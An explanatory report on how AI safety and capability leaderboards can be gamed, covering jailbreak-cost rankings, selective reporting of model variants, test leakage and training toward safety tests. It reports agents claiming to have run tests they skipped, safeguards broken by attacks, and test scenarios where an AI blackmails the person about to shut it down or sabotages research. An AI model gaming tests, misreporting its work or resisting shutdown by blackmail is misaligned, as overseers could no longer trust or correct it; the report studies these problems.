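Agents that began by using a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. An agent that has already recognised a harmful request may be more likely to begin by writing, so this difference does not show that making agents write first would make them safer. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking some action. A test that scores only the final answer would count those cases as refusals.

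Arena describes the ranking as a preview and plans to test closed models in the same way. The use of AI models as graders is another reason for caution. Arena found in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. Those judges were choosing the better of two answers, and the bias may not appear when they decide whether an answer is harmful. But Arena should check whether it does, because the ranking includes models related to a grader.

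### From model scores to company grades

All five scoreboards rate models and leave readers to draw conclusions about developers. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index instead gives companies letter grades, which depend partly on their models' benchmark results.

Those results are only a small part of the evidence. The wiki page *Alignment Progress* summarises the Winter 2025 edition, which used more than 30 indicators in six areas. The highest overall grade was a C+, which Anthropic and OpenAI received. Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta and xAI each got a D. If all the indicators counted equally, a company could gain only about 3% of the total by going from the worst possible result to the best on one of them. The actual gain could be larger, because a striking test result may influence how a reviewer sees everything else.

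The companies did worst on planning for existential safety, meaning the prevention of a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from, and none scored above a D in that area. A higher refusal rate would not help much, because the reviewers are assessing the company's plans for systems that do not exist yet. A developer that gamed every public safety test could therefore improve its grade somewhat, but it would still need plans and policies that reviewers found convincing.

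The institute grades companies partly on their models' benchmark scores, and in the 2026 edition it also advised Mistral to raise its own models' scores.

### Where the scores agree and disagree

No single model appears in the headline results of every scoreboard, partly because developers release new models every few months, so the table compares developers and gives the model in brackets. A dash means that the headline results give no figure or placing for that developer.

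| Developer | FAR.AI: cost to defeat safeguards, July | Arena: Alignment Index, October | Gray Swan: chemical safeguards broken per attempt, November | Future of Life Institute: company grade, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Over $14,000 (Claude Fable 5) | Among the highest (Claude Opus 5.5) | – | C+ |
| OpenAI | Over $14,000 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Among the highest (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | C+ |
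| Google | Under $300 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | – | 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | C |
| xAI | $58 (Grok 4.5) | Among the highest (Grok 4.7) | – | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI do well wherever they appear, and Google trails OpenAI on both tests of resistance to attack. FAR.AI's results and the institute's grades put the same two companies on top. This is weak evidence that the two sources agree, because two random rankings of four developers would have the same top two one time in six.

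The results for xAI are harder to reconcile. Grok was the easiest of four models to break in July, and a later version was among the best-behaved agents in October. The company may have improved its model in those three months, but the two tests also measure different things. FAR.AI's attacker wants the model to do harm, while most of Arena's users want it to finish their work without deleting anything important. A filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons will not stop an agent from claiming to have run a test that it skipped. Depending on which result they saw, someone could reasonably call xAI one of the safest developers or one of the least safe.

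Results can differ as much for a single model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second of 15 on Arena's agent safety ranking, complying in 8.4% of runs. But Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% when they attacked its safeguards. The two studies used different requests, but most of the difference probably comes from how hard the testers tried. An average user would find Kimi quite safe, but its safeguards would hardly hinder a competent attacker.

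Some evidence suggests that safety scores should agree more than this. Petrova and Burden sorted their scenarios into 37 kinds of behaviour, from honesty to accepting correction, and found that models which did well on one kind tended to do well on others. A single general factor explained a substantial part of the variation, much as general intelligence does for people's scores on different mental tests. If the factor is real, we could learn a lot about a model from a few good tests.

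However, the same AI judge graded all of those conversations, and a judge biased toward a model's style may give it higher scores on everything. The factor also describes how models tend to behave, whereas FAR.AI's and Gray Swan's tests of safeguards depend partly on the filters and monitors that a developer puts around the model. A company can buy, copy or switch off these protections without changing the model. Finding out how much of the disagreement comes from the models themselves would require testing the same models in the same month, with and without their filters.

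### Where a developer could influence a score

A developer can influence a score in four main ways. It may know the test items, or know enough about them to train for them. It may recognise the tester's traffic by the account or the prompts and treat it differently. It may run filters on the endpoint that change what the tester sees, which is legitimate if ordinary users get the same filters. It may also affect which version of the model the tester uses.

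The choice of version can matter a great deal, even when it is made openly. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) lists several models more than once, at different settings for how much effort they put into a task. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 1,275 at its highest setting, which put it ninth, and 1,190 at medium, which left it outside the top 15. The index measures coding skill, and safety may depend less on effort, but a table that listed only "GPT-6.1 Terra" would hide the difference.

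Keeping test items private protects a test from only some of this. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every prompt a tester sends and could in principle pick the test items out of its logs. Open-weight models avoid that problem if the tester downloads them and runs them privately. With open weights, everyone can also see exactly which version the tester used.

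The table lists these opportunities for gaming each score. They follow from how each test works and are not evidence that a developer has done anything wrong.

| Score | Known items | Identifiable tester traffic | Filters on the endpoint | Choice of version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, AI Security Leaderboard | Partial: the attack types are public, but FAR.AI held some attacks back | High: several hundred thousand prompts built from shared parts | Count towards the score by design | Developer controls what the endpoint serves |
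| Arena, Alignment Index | Low: users bring their own tasks | Moderate: requests may show that they come from Arena's Agent Mode | Could affect closed models | Effort setting and version both matter |
| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | High for four public tests, lower for its own | High for closed models, because public items are easy to recognise; none for open-weight models | Count for closed models only | Developer controls the endpoint of a closed model; open weights are fixed |
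| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Low at first, but closed developers receive the prompts | Moderate: developers may recognise the account or style of attack | Could affect closed models | One report per model, but the developer controls a closed endpoint |
| Arena, agent safety ranking | Low: Arena selected the requests from real conversations | None if Arena runs the downloaded weights itself | None if Arena runs the downloaded weights itself | Low: outsiders can check the weights |
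| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | High where it relies on public benchmarks | Depends on the tests behind each result | Depends on the tests behind each result | Depends on which models those tests cover |

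## Choosing which version of a model is tested

A developer can get a better published score without improving the model it releases, by choosing which version the testers see. It might submit a version it never releases, as Meta did with Llama 4 in April 2025. Or it might test many versions privately and publish only the best result, which is selective reporting. Both practices came to light on Arena, then called LMArena, and most of the arguments about them also apply to safety scores.

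### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released two open-weight Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Maverick quickly took second place on LMArena with a rating of 1,417 points, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta highlighted the rating in its announcement.

However, the version of Maverick that scored 1,417 points was not the one people could download, and Meta had partly disclosed this. The announcement, reproduced in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena," which combined the low price of one model with the high rating of another. In small print elsewhere, Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

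Users soon noticed that the released Maverick did not give the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also promised to tighten its rules and to rate the released version.

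The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the released version was in 32nd place by 12 April. The fall from 2nd to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models on the leaderboard were often only a few points apart. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, which is respectable but well below second.

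LMArena already had a statistical adjustment, called style control, that tries to remove the effect of length and formatting from the ratings. It moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so someone who relied on the adjusted ranking would still have badly overestimated the model Meta released.

It is unclear whether Meta broke any rules. The Verge and heise online (*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*) reported that LMArena did not explicitly forbid customised versions, and heise online noted that the entry's name included "Experimental". But LMSYS (2024), the group that originally ran the site, had published a policy limiting the leaderboard to models that other people could use through open weights, an API or a public service. Read literally, that policy would have excluded the experimental version.

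Arena now has a stricter policy, last updated in April 2026. A developer that wants a rating before release must confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model public within two weeks of the score appearing. If the versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena must initially rely on the developer's confirmation, because checking that two endpoints serve the same model takes special methods.

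A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets, and blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting up the models. Neither response explains why Meta advertised a rating for a model it did not release.

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 was released. After leaving the company, he told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He did not lead the team that built Llama 4, so his account may be second-hand. Meta did tune a version for conversation and then advertise its rating, but we don't know whether anyone there set out to mislead people, and the "Experimental" label is slight evidence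 that nobody did.

Willison told The Verge that Maverick's second place had "really impressed" him. After learning that a separate version of the model had earned it, he called the score "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use that version.

### How votes become ratings

How much a developer can gain by testing many versions depends on how Arena calculates its ratings. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from paired contests. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning, and Arena's operators choose the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable under that formula.

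Suppose model A beats model B in 640 of 1,000 contests, and B beats model C just as often. The best-fitting ratings put A 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. These ratings are fairer than average win rates because a model gets less credit for beating weak opponents.

The ratings are only estimates, because each model meets a limited number of voters. In Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the standard error of a rating, meaning its typical error from luck, comes out as roughly

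standard error = 347 / √n

where n is the number of votes and the contests are close to even. After 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6.3 points, so the rating will usually be within 12 points of the true value. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

The method assumes that a model's recorded contests are a fair sample of how it performs. If a developer enters several versions and keeps the one with the highest rating, that rating probably comes from a lucky sample.

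### Twenty-seven private variants

Several of Singh's co-authors worked at Cohere, a company that submits its models to Arena. They began investigating because one of those models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its competitors, and they learned from the organisers that some companies were testing several variants privately. This history, which they disclosed in the paper, gave them a motive to find fault, but it also led them to collect data that nobody else had published.

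Between January and March 2025, the researchers' program regularly visited Arena and recorded 5,864 contests. It asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them. Arena discards votes in contests where a model reveals its identity, so these visits should not have affected the ratings.

The program identified 64 private models from ten providers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, under code names such as "kronus" and "deep-inertia", and 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none on either.

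A model's answers about its origins can be wrong. Some of LMArena's experimental systems, for example, gave ChatGPT as their name. A few of Meta's 27 variants also gave identifying answers only once or twice in the sample, while others did so dozens of times. The count of 27 is still probably about right, and LMArena did not dispute it in its published reply.

We can't tell from the number of variants what Meta did with them. Developers usually finish training with several candidates that are good at different things, and trying them on real users is a sensible way to choose among them. Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they could not measure how much Meta gained from having 27. They also suspected that private testing went back further, because in November 2024 Google took first place, lost it to OpenAI six days later, and regained it the next day with another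 model. That timing is consistent with testing several models in parallel, but a company might simply have had a finished model ready.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Singh and colleagues prove that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose that a developer tests N versions whose scores vary independently around the same average, and let F(x) be the chance that any one score is at most x. The highest score is at most x only if all N scores are, so

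P(highest score ≤ x) = F(x)^N

If F(x) is 0.5 and N is 10, this chance is about 0.001. Whenever F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, raising it to a power of two or more makes it smaller, so the highest score is more likely than a single score to exceed x. Adding up these differences over every x gives

average highest score − average single score = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

which is above zero as long as the scores vary at all. No one has to cheat on any individual test for this to happen.

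If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain depends only on the number of versions and the spread of their scores. The table covers a hypothetical case in which all the versions are identical and each gets 3,000 votes, so the whole gain is luck.

| Versions tested | Average lead of the highest score, in standard errors | Average gain in Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
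| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

Going from 1 version to 10 increases the gain by almost 10 points, while going from 10 to 50 increases it by fewer than 5. A limit of ten private versions would therefore prevent less of this inflation than it might seem to.

Real variants are not identical, so Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the variants' true ratings varied around 1,200. Even in its later version, the paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in the main text and about 50 points from 20 in an appendix. If the true ratings follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. Neither should be treated as an estimate of what any company gained.

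The researchers also tested the effect on the site itself. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

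### LMArena's reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It complained that the paper left out the error margins for the identical copies, which were 27 points either way for the higher score and about 20 for the lower. The margins overlap, so the scores are not evidence that the copies performed differently.

This is true, but Singh and colleagues already knew that the copies were the same. They wanted to show that luck alone can separate two entries. With margins that wide, two identical models would differ by about 14 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Because the margins overlap, a developer that can see both scores and keep the 1,069 gains several places without changing the model.

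LMArena's second objection was that the simulation's result depended on a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the reply, adds that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve and did not use the Bradley-Terry model. This objection holds, so the 100-point figure should be dropped. The two Aya-Vision-32B variants suggest that real candidates can differ noticeably. But one pair is not enough to estimate how much variants usually differ, and the researchers describe the scores as the extremes of what the two obtained.

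LMArena ran a simulation based on real votes and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' formula for identical variants gives 17.7 points in the same situation, but it uses an approximation that is too high for 50 variants. The more exact figure in the table is 14.3, so the two sides are closer here than the tone of the argument suggests.

A model that gains 11 points would win about 51.6% of contests against an opponent that was previously its equal, a difference few users would notice. The gain can still matter in a crowded ranking, where four models scored between the identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

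LMArena added that even this gain disappears as new visitors vote. If Arena pools old and new votes equally, a model that starts with 11 lucky points from 3,000 votes would keep about 5.5 of them after 3,000 more votes, and about 1 after 27,000 more. This is a strength of a live leaderboard, but journalists and investors focus mostly on a model's launch-day score, which still includes the lucky points. LMArena seems to have accepted some of this criticism. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes after release.

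LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It had helped Cohere itself to test nine unreleased models in 2025. That weakens the claim of a secret privilege, although some of those nine were part of the researchers' experiment. But LMArena promised to "explicitly state" that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this clear. A laboratory that doesn't know it may submit several variants is at a disadvantage even if LMArena would have accepted them.

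LMArena had first responded that it only publishes the score of the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that a company could follow this rule and still submit dozens of models, then release whichever scored highest. Willison wanted a footnote for each leading model, giving the number of variants tested and the scores of the unreleased ones.

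### A lucky score or a better model

LMArena argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best model. If one variant really is better, choosing and releasing it benefits everyone who uses it. LMArena points out in a technical note that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* combines gains from choosing a better variant with gains from pure luck.

If we know how much the variants truly differ, we can work out how much of the chosen variant's lead is real and how much is luck. As with the customer who picks the top scorer of fifty models, the real share is the variance of the true ratings divided by the total variance, which includes the variance due to luck.

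Suppose a developer tests 27 variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with 3,000 votes each. The best score will be about 42 points above the variants' average, of which about 38 points are real and about 4 are luck. If the variants are identical, the best score is expected to be 13 points above the average, all of it due to luck. So when the variants differ more, picking the best one raises the developer's score more, but the increase is less misleading because less of it is luck.

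This largely clears LMArena for customers who want to compare released models, but it is less reassuring for people who want to compare developers. Singh and colleagues describe a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because the weaker family's developer can test several variants while the other developer submits only one. Suppose the weaker family averages 1,200 and the stronger one averages 1,210, each with a true spread of 20 points. The best of ten variants from the weaker family will score about 1,232, while a single model from the stronger family will score 1,210 on average. The ranking would usually be right about which released model is better, but wrong about which developer generally makes better models.

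The argument also assumes that voters reward what users want. According to The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. But people who vote after reading one or two answers may prefer long, cheerful replies that would annoy them at work.

Above all, the developer has to release the variant that it tested. Meta's 27 private variants are a separate issue from the one unreleased version on the public leaderboard, though the two are easy to confuse. Luck can explain very little of the gap between the experimental Maverick in 2nd place and the released version in 32nd. The experimental version was really better at winning votes. LMArena's point that luck fades as votes accumulate does not help here, because more votes would only have made the high rating more precise. The rating was accurate, but for a model that nobody could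 use outside LMArena.

### The same selection on a safety test

The same arithmetic applies when a developer reports how often its model fails a safety test. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of failing on each of 500 prompts. The standard error of its measured failure rate is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

A single run will usually show a failure rate between about 2.3% and 5.7%. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest result, the expected figure is about

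4% − 1.54 × 0.88 = 2.65%

The published failure rate is a third lower than the true rate, although the model has not changed and every run was genuine. If the developer instead published the average of the ten runs, the expected figure would be 4%, with a standard error of 0.28 percentage points.

This example assumes that failures are independent between runs, but a model may fail repeatedly on the same prompts. If it always failed on the same 20 prompts and never on the others, every run would have a failure rate of exactly 4%, and there would be no better run to select. MiniMax's model on Arena's agent safety ranking fell between these two cases, since it complied fairly consistently with some requests and refused others.

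Related variants that take the same test also tend to share their mistakes. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained families of variants from the same starting models and compared their overall scores on two capability tests. The typical correlation between two variants' scores was between 0.42 and 0.58 for most families, and 0.81 for a family trained on people's preferences. Such correlation reduces the inflation but does not eliminate it. In the safety example, ten variants with the same true failure rate would have an expected best result of about 3.05% at a correlation of 0.5, and about 3.4% at a correlation of 0.81.

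Yang and Chen also calculated how large a lead has to be before it counts as evidence that one developer's model beats another's. A developer that tests 27 related variants needs the same lead as one that tests 5 to 19 independent variants, depending on how strongly the related variants' scores correlate. Outsiders usually don't know the number of variants or the correlation, so no single correction works. Yang and Chen suggest asking how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. For the top model on one older leaderboard, the number is 20 if the variants' scores correlate at 0.56.

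On that leaderboard, one provider's model ranked just above another's in 394 cases, but only three of those leads were statistically significant by an ordinary test, even before adjusting for hidden variants. A one-place difference between two developers is therefore often noise, whether or not either of them was selective about which variants it published.

The smallest test in a combined score can account for most of its chance variation. In one of Yang and Chen's families, a mathematics test with 1,319 questions accounted for 91% of the chance variation in the combined score, while a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions accounted for 9%. The same could happen to a safety index that gives several tests equal weight. A developer that picked the highest-scoring of many variants would then mostly be picking the one that got lucky on the smallest test.

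Variants can also differ in their true failure rates. Suppose ten variants have true failure rates that average 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer picks the one that fails least often on the 500 prompts. Its measured failure rate will be about 1.95% on average, and its true rate about 2.8%. If the developer releases that variant, users get a safer model than a random choice would have given them, but the published failure rate is almost a point too low. If the developer releases an ordinary variant from the same family, perhaps because users find it more helpful, the published rate is still 1.95% but the released model's true rate is 4%.

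New votes correct an Arena rating, but a system card's 1.95% failure rate stays the same until someone tests the model again with different prompts.

### Safety results from an earlier version

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, describes a milder mismatch. OpenAI ran its standard tests of harmful content on the released version, but it tested for dangerous capabilities on a near-final checkpoint. Outside red-teamers, who try to provoke dangerous behaviour, used the same checkpoint. Later training improved how the model followed instructions and formatting requests, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

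That judgment may well have been right, since the underlying model was the same. But a model that follows instructions better might also follow harmful ones better, and only repeating the tests would have shown whether this one did. OpenAI disclosed the difference, and nothing in the card suggests that it chose the earlier checkpoint because that one looked safer. The reason may simply be that outside testing takes time, and developers often keep training while it goes on. Testing an earlier checkpoint weakens the evidence about the released model, but it is gaming only if the developer uses the difference to get a better score.

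A developer that wanted to do that could report different versions on different tests, much as LeCun said Meta's team had done. If the imaginary strict and relaxed models from the Artificial Analysis example were two variants with the same name, the developer could publish the strict one's 95% refusal rate as its safety result and the relaxed one's 94% rate of answering harmless requests as its helpfulness result. Both figures would be accurate, but no customer could get a model with both.

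## Training a model toward a known test

Publishing the luckiest of several variants leaves the models unchanged, but a developer can also train a model to do better on a particular test. In recent experiments, training toward one safety test barely improved a model's behaviour elsewhere, while training toward several at once improved it considerably.

### From copied answers to repeated tuning

The crudest method is to train the model on the test's own questions and answers. A developer can also train it on thousands of new questions of the same kind. Another method, which engineers call hill-climbing, is to adjust the training recipe repeatedly and keep whatever raises the score.

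*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test's own items, and "benchmaxxing" for optimising toward a test without them. A model that has been trained on the items may be able to recite them. Benchmaxxing involves only similar questions, so its main sign is instead a score that falls when someone rewrites the test questions.

### Models that recite the test

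The clearest evidence that test items have leaked into a model's training data is that the model recites them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined four public base models, which have learned from a huge body of text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one programming problem, it reproduced a typing error from the original.

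The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Original average | Average with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
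| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

The leak is well established, but the correction that drops ERNIE from first place to last is harsh. It assumes that the model could not have solved any recited item without having seen it. The correction lowers ERNIE's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 91% to 17%, and a model this capable can surely solve more than 17% of grade-school problems. ERNIE would keep its overall lead if it could have answered about 70% of the discounted items unaided. That is quite possible, since the other models average nearly 80% with much less leakage, so the reversal of the ranking is not well established.

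The leak also doesn't prove that anyone at Baidu meant to cheat, since a developer can include old tests in its training data by accident. But DeepSeek and the developer of Hy3 drew on the same internet, and their models recited far fewer test items, so a developer can avoid leakage on this scale.

There are also signs that test material leaked into the later stages of training. Terminal-Bench gives agents tasks to do on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check.

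A model could have learned the usual ranges from a music textbook, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems. But Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned unstated test rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor did so on only one. In an earlier study that the researchers were replicating, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, and the model kept following the original rule. That is hard to explain unless the model had been trained on something very close to the test.

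### Why similar questions and repeated tuning look like ordinary work

Any developer that wants a model to be good at mathematics trains it on mathematics problems. If those problems resemble the ones in a public test, an outsider cannot tell from the training data whether the developer was teaching mathematics or coaching for the test. The difference is in how much the model also improves on mathematics problems unlike those in the test.

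*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how far the gains from such training extend. Researchers trained the open model Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in each of three tests and kept the other half out of training. Scores usually rose on both halves, by amounts within 3 percentage points of each other. For two of the tests, MuSR and ZebraLogic, scores on a second test from a similar field did not improve. The third was a programming test, and training on its reworded items also raised scores on HumanEval, another programming test.

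Holding back some of a test's questions can fail to reveal gaming. The model had never seen the second half of MuSR, yet its score there rose almost as much as on the first half, while its score on a similar test did not change. A better check uses questions that someone else wrote, in another format.

*Benchmark Shadows* (2026) describes gains that are large on a targeted test and small everywhere else, and notes that they can arise even when no test items have leaked. For example, a model trained mostly on scanned documents and forms may get excellent scores on document tests but still reason poorly. The developer might have chosen that training data to raise the score, or because its customers have a lot of forms.

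Repeated tuning is harder still to recognise, because every developer needs some test to decide which changes to keep. Suppose a developer tries twenty changes to its training recipe, one after another, and checks each on a safety test with 500 prompts. None of the changes makes the model any safer. Each one alters the result on about ten prompts at random, as often for the better as for the worse, and the developer keeps a change only if the score goes up. The net effect of a change has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 prompts, so the average gain per attempt is

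0.4 × 3.2 ≈ 1.3 prompts, or about 0.25 percentage points

After twenty attempts the score is about 5 points higher, provided that later changes don't undo the earlier lucky gains. If the developer had instead made twenty variants of the same starting model and picked the best, it would have gained only about 1.2 points. Lucky gains add up when each choice builds on the last, and the engineers making the choices may believe they are making progress.

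### Training on Arena's own data

Arena has no fixed list of prompts to train on, but a company that serves its model through its own endpoint can keep every prompt the model receives from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Visitors also repeat one another's prompts. In January, 7.3% of the prompts in the researchers' December 2024 sample appeared again word for word.

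To measure how useful such data is, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' training examples. The rest came from Cohere's usual mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks, and the length of training was the same for all three.

The researchers then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

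| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Under Arena's rating formula, raising a model's win rate against the same opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points. Picking the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants gains about 13. About three quarters of the 200 points came from raising Arena's share of the training data to 30%, so a developer could benefit without devoting most of its training to Arena.

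LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed list of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain this much on the live site. Singh and colleagues had relied on the 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena rankings. But a correlation across models trained in many different ways may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. LMArena is right that nobody has shown a gain this large with real voters, but some gain still seems likely because the training data came from the same visitors who vote.

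The flat MMLU scores are also limited evidence of narrow learning, because chat conversations probably wouldn't teach a model more academic facts. The extra Arena data could still have made the model better at conversation in general, which would be a real improvement. Conversational prompts from outside Arena would have been a better comparison.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that soon became a standard measure of coding ability. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tasks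 and leaked solutions as the reasons.

Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that was not in the task description. The flaws make about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks nearly impossible, so a model that had never seen the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. This close to the ceiling, knowing what the hidden tests check for is one of the few ways left to gain points.

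Some models did seem to know the tasks already. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a setting that appeared in the project's later release notes but not in the task. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task to check for memorization. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. The tasks come from public code that many developers train on, so the models could have memorized them without anyone cheating. OpenAI competes with the other two developers, but it found the first signs of memorization in its own model.

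OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes about signs of memorisation to their launch announcements that spring, but still published the scores.

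A coding score can also overstate a model's usefulness even when the test hasn't leaked. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. Even so, a developer that tunes its model to pass these tests is tuning it to write fixes that maintainers would accept only about half the time.

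It is less clear how common deliberate tuning is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) divided benchmarks into those developers were likely to optimise for and those they weren't. It estimated each model's ability separately from each group and checked whether the difference was larger than random groupings would produce. It found no statistically significant sign of gaming. This is evidence against large and widespread inflation up to 2025, but an average over many models could easily miss a few developers that tune heavily.

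### Training on cases like the safety test

The clearest evidence on safety tests comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. In 2025 the company published fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could do something seriously wrong to reach its goal. In one, the model learns from company emails that the person about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training models out of this behaviour. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the base models behind them. Anthropic had finished the first stage of training these models before it published the scenarios, so none of them could have memorised the test during that stage.

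The researchers first trained directly toward the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test, each offering the AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or pieces of words) in which the AI didn't use it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

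The researchers then changed the answers by adding instructions that told the model to think carefully about ethics while it generated the transcripts. They removed those instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts made the same choices but was more likely to explain them in terms of its values. Training on the new transcripts lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

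Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. They consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. A published score of 1% would look excellent, but it would not show that the model misbehaves less in other situations.

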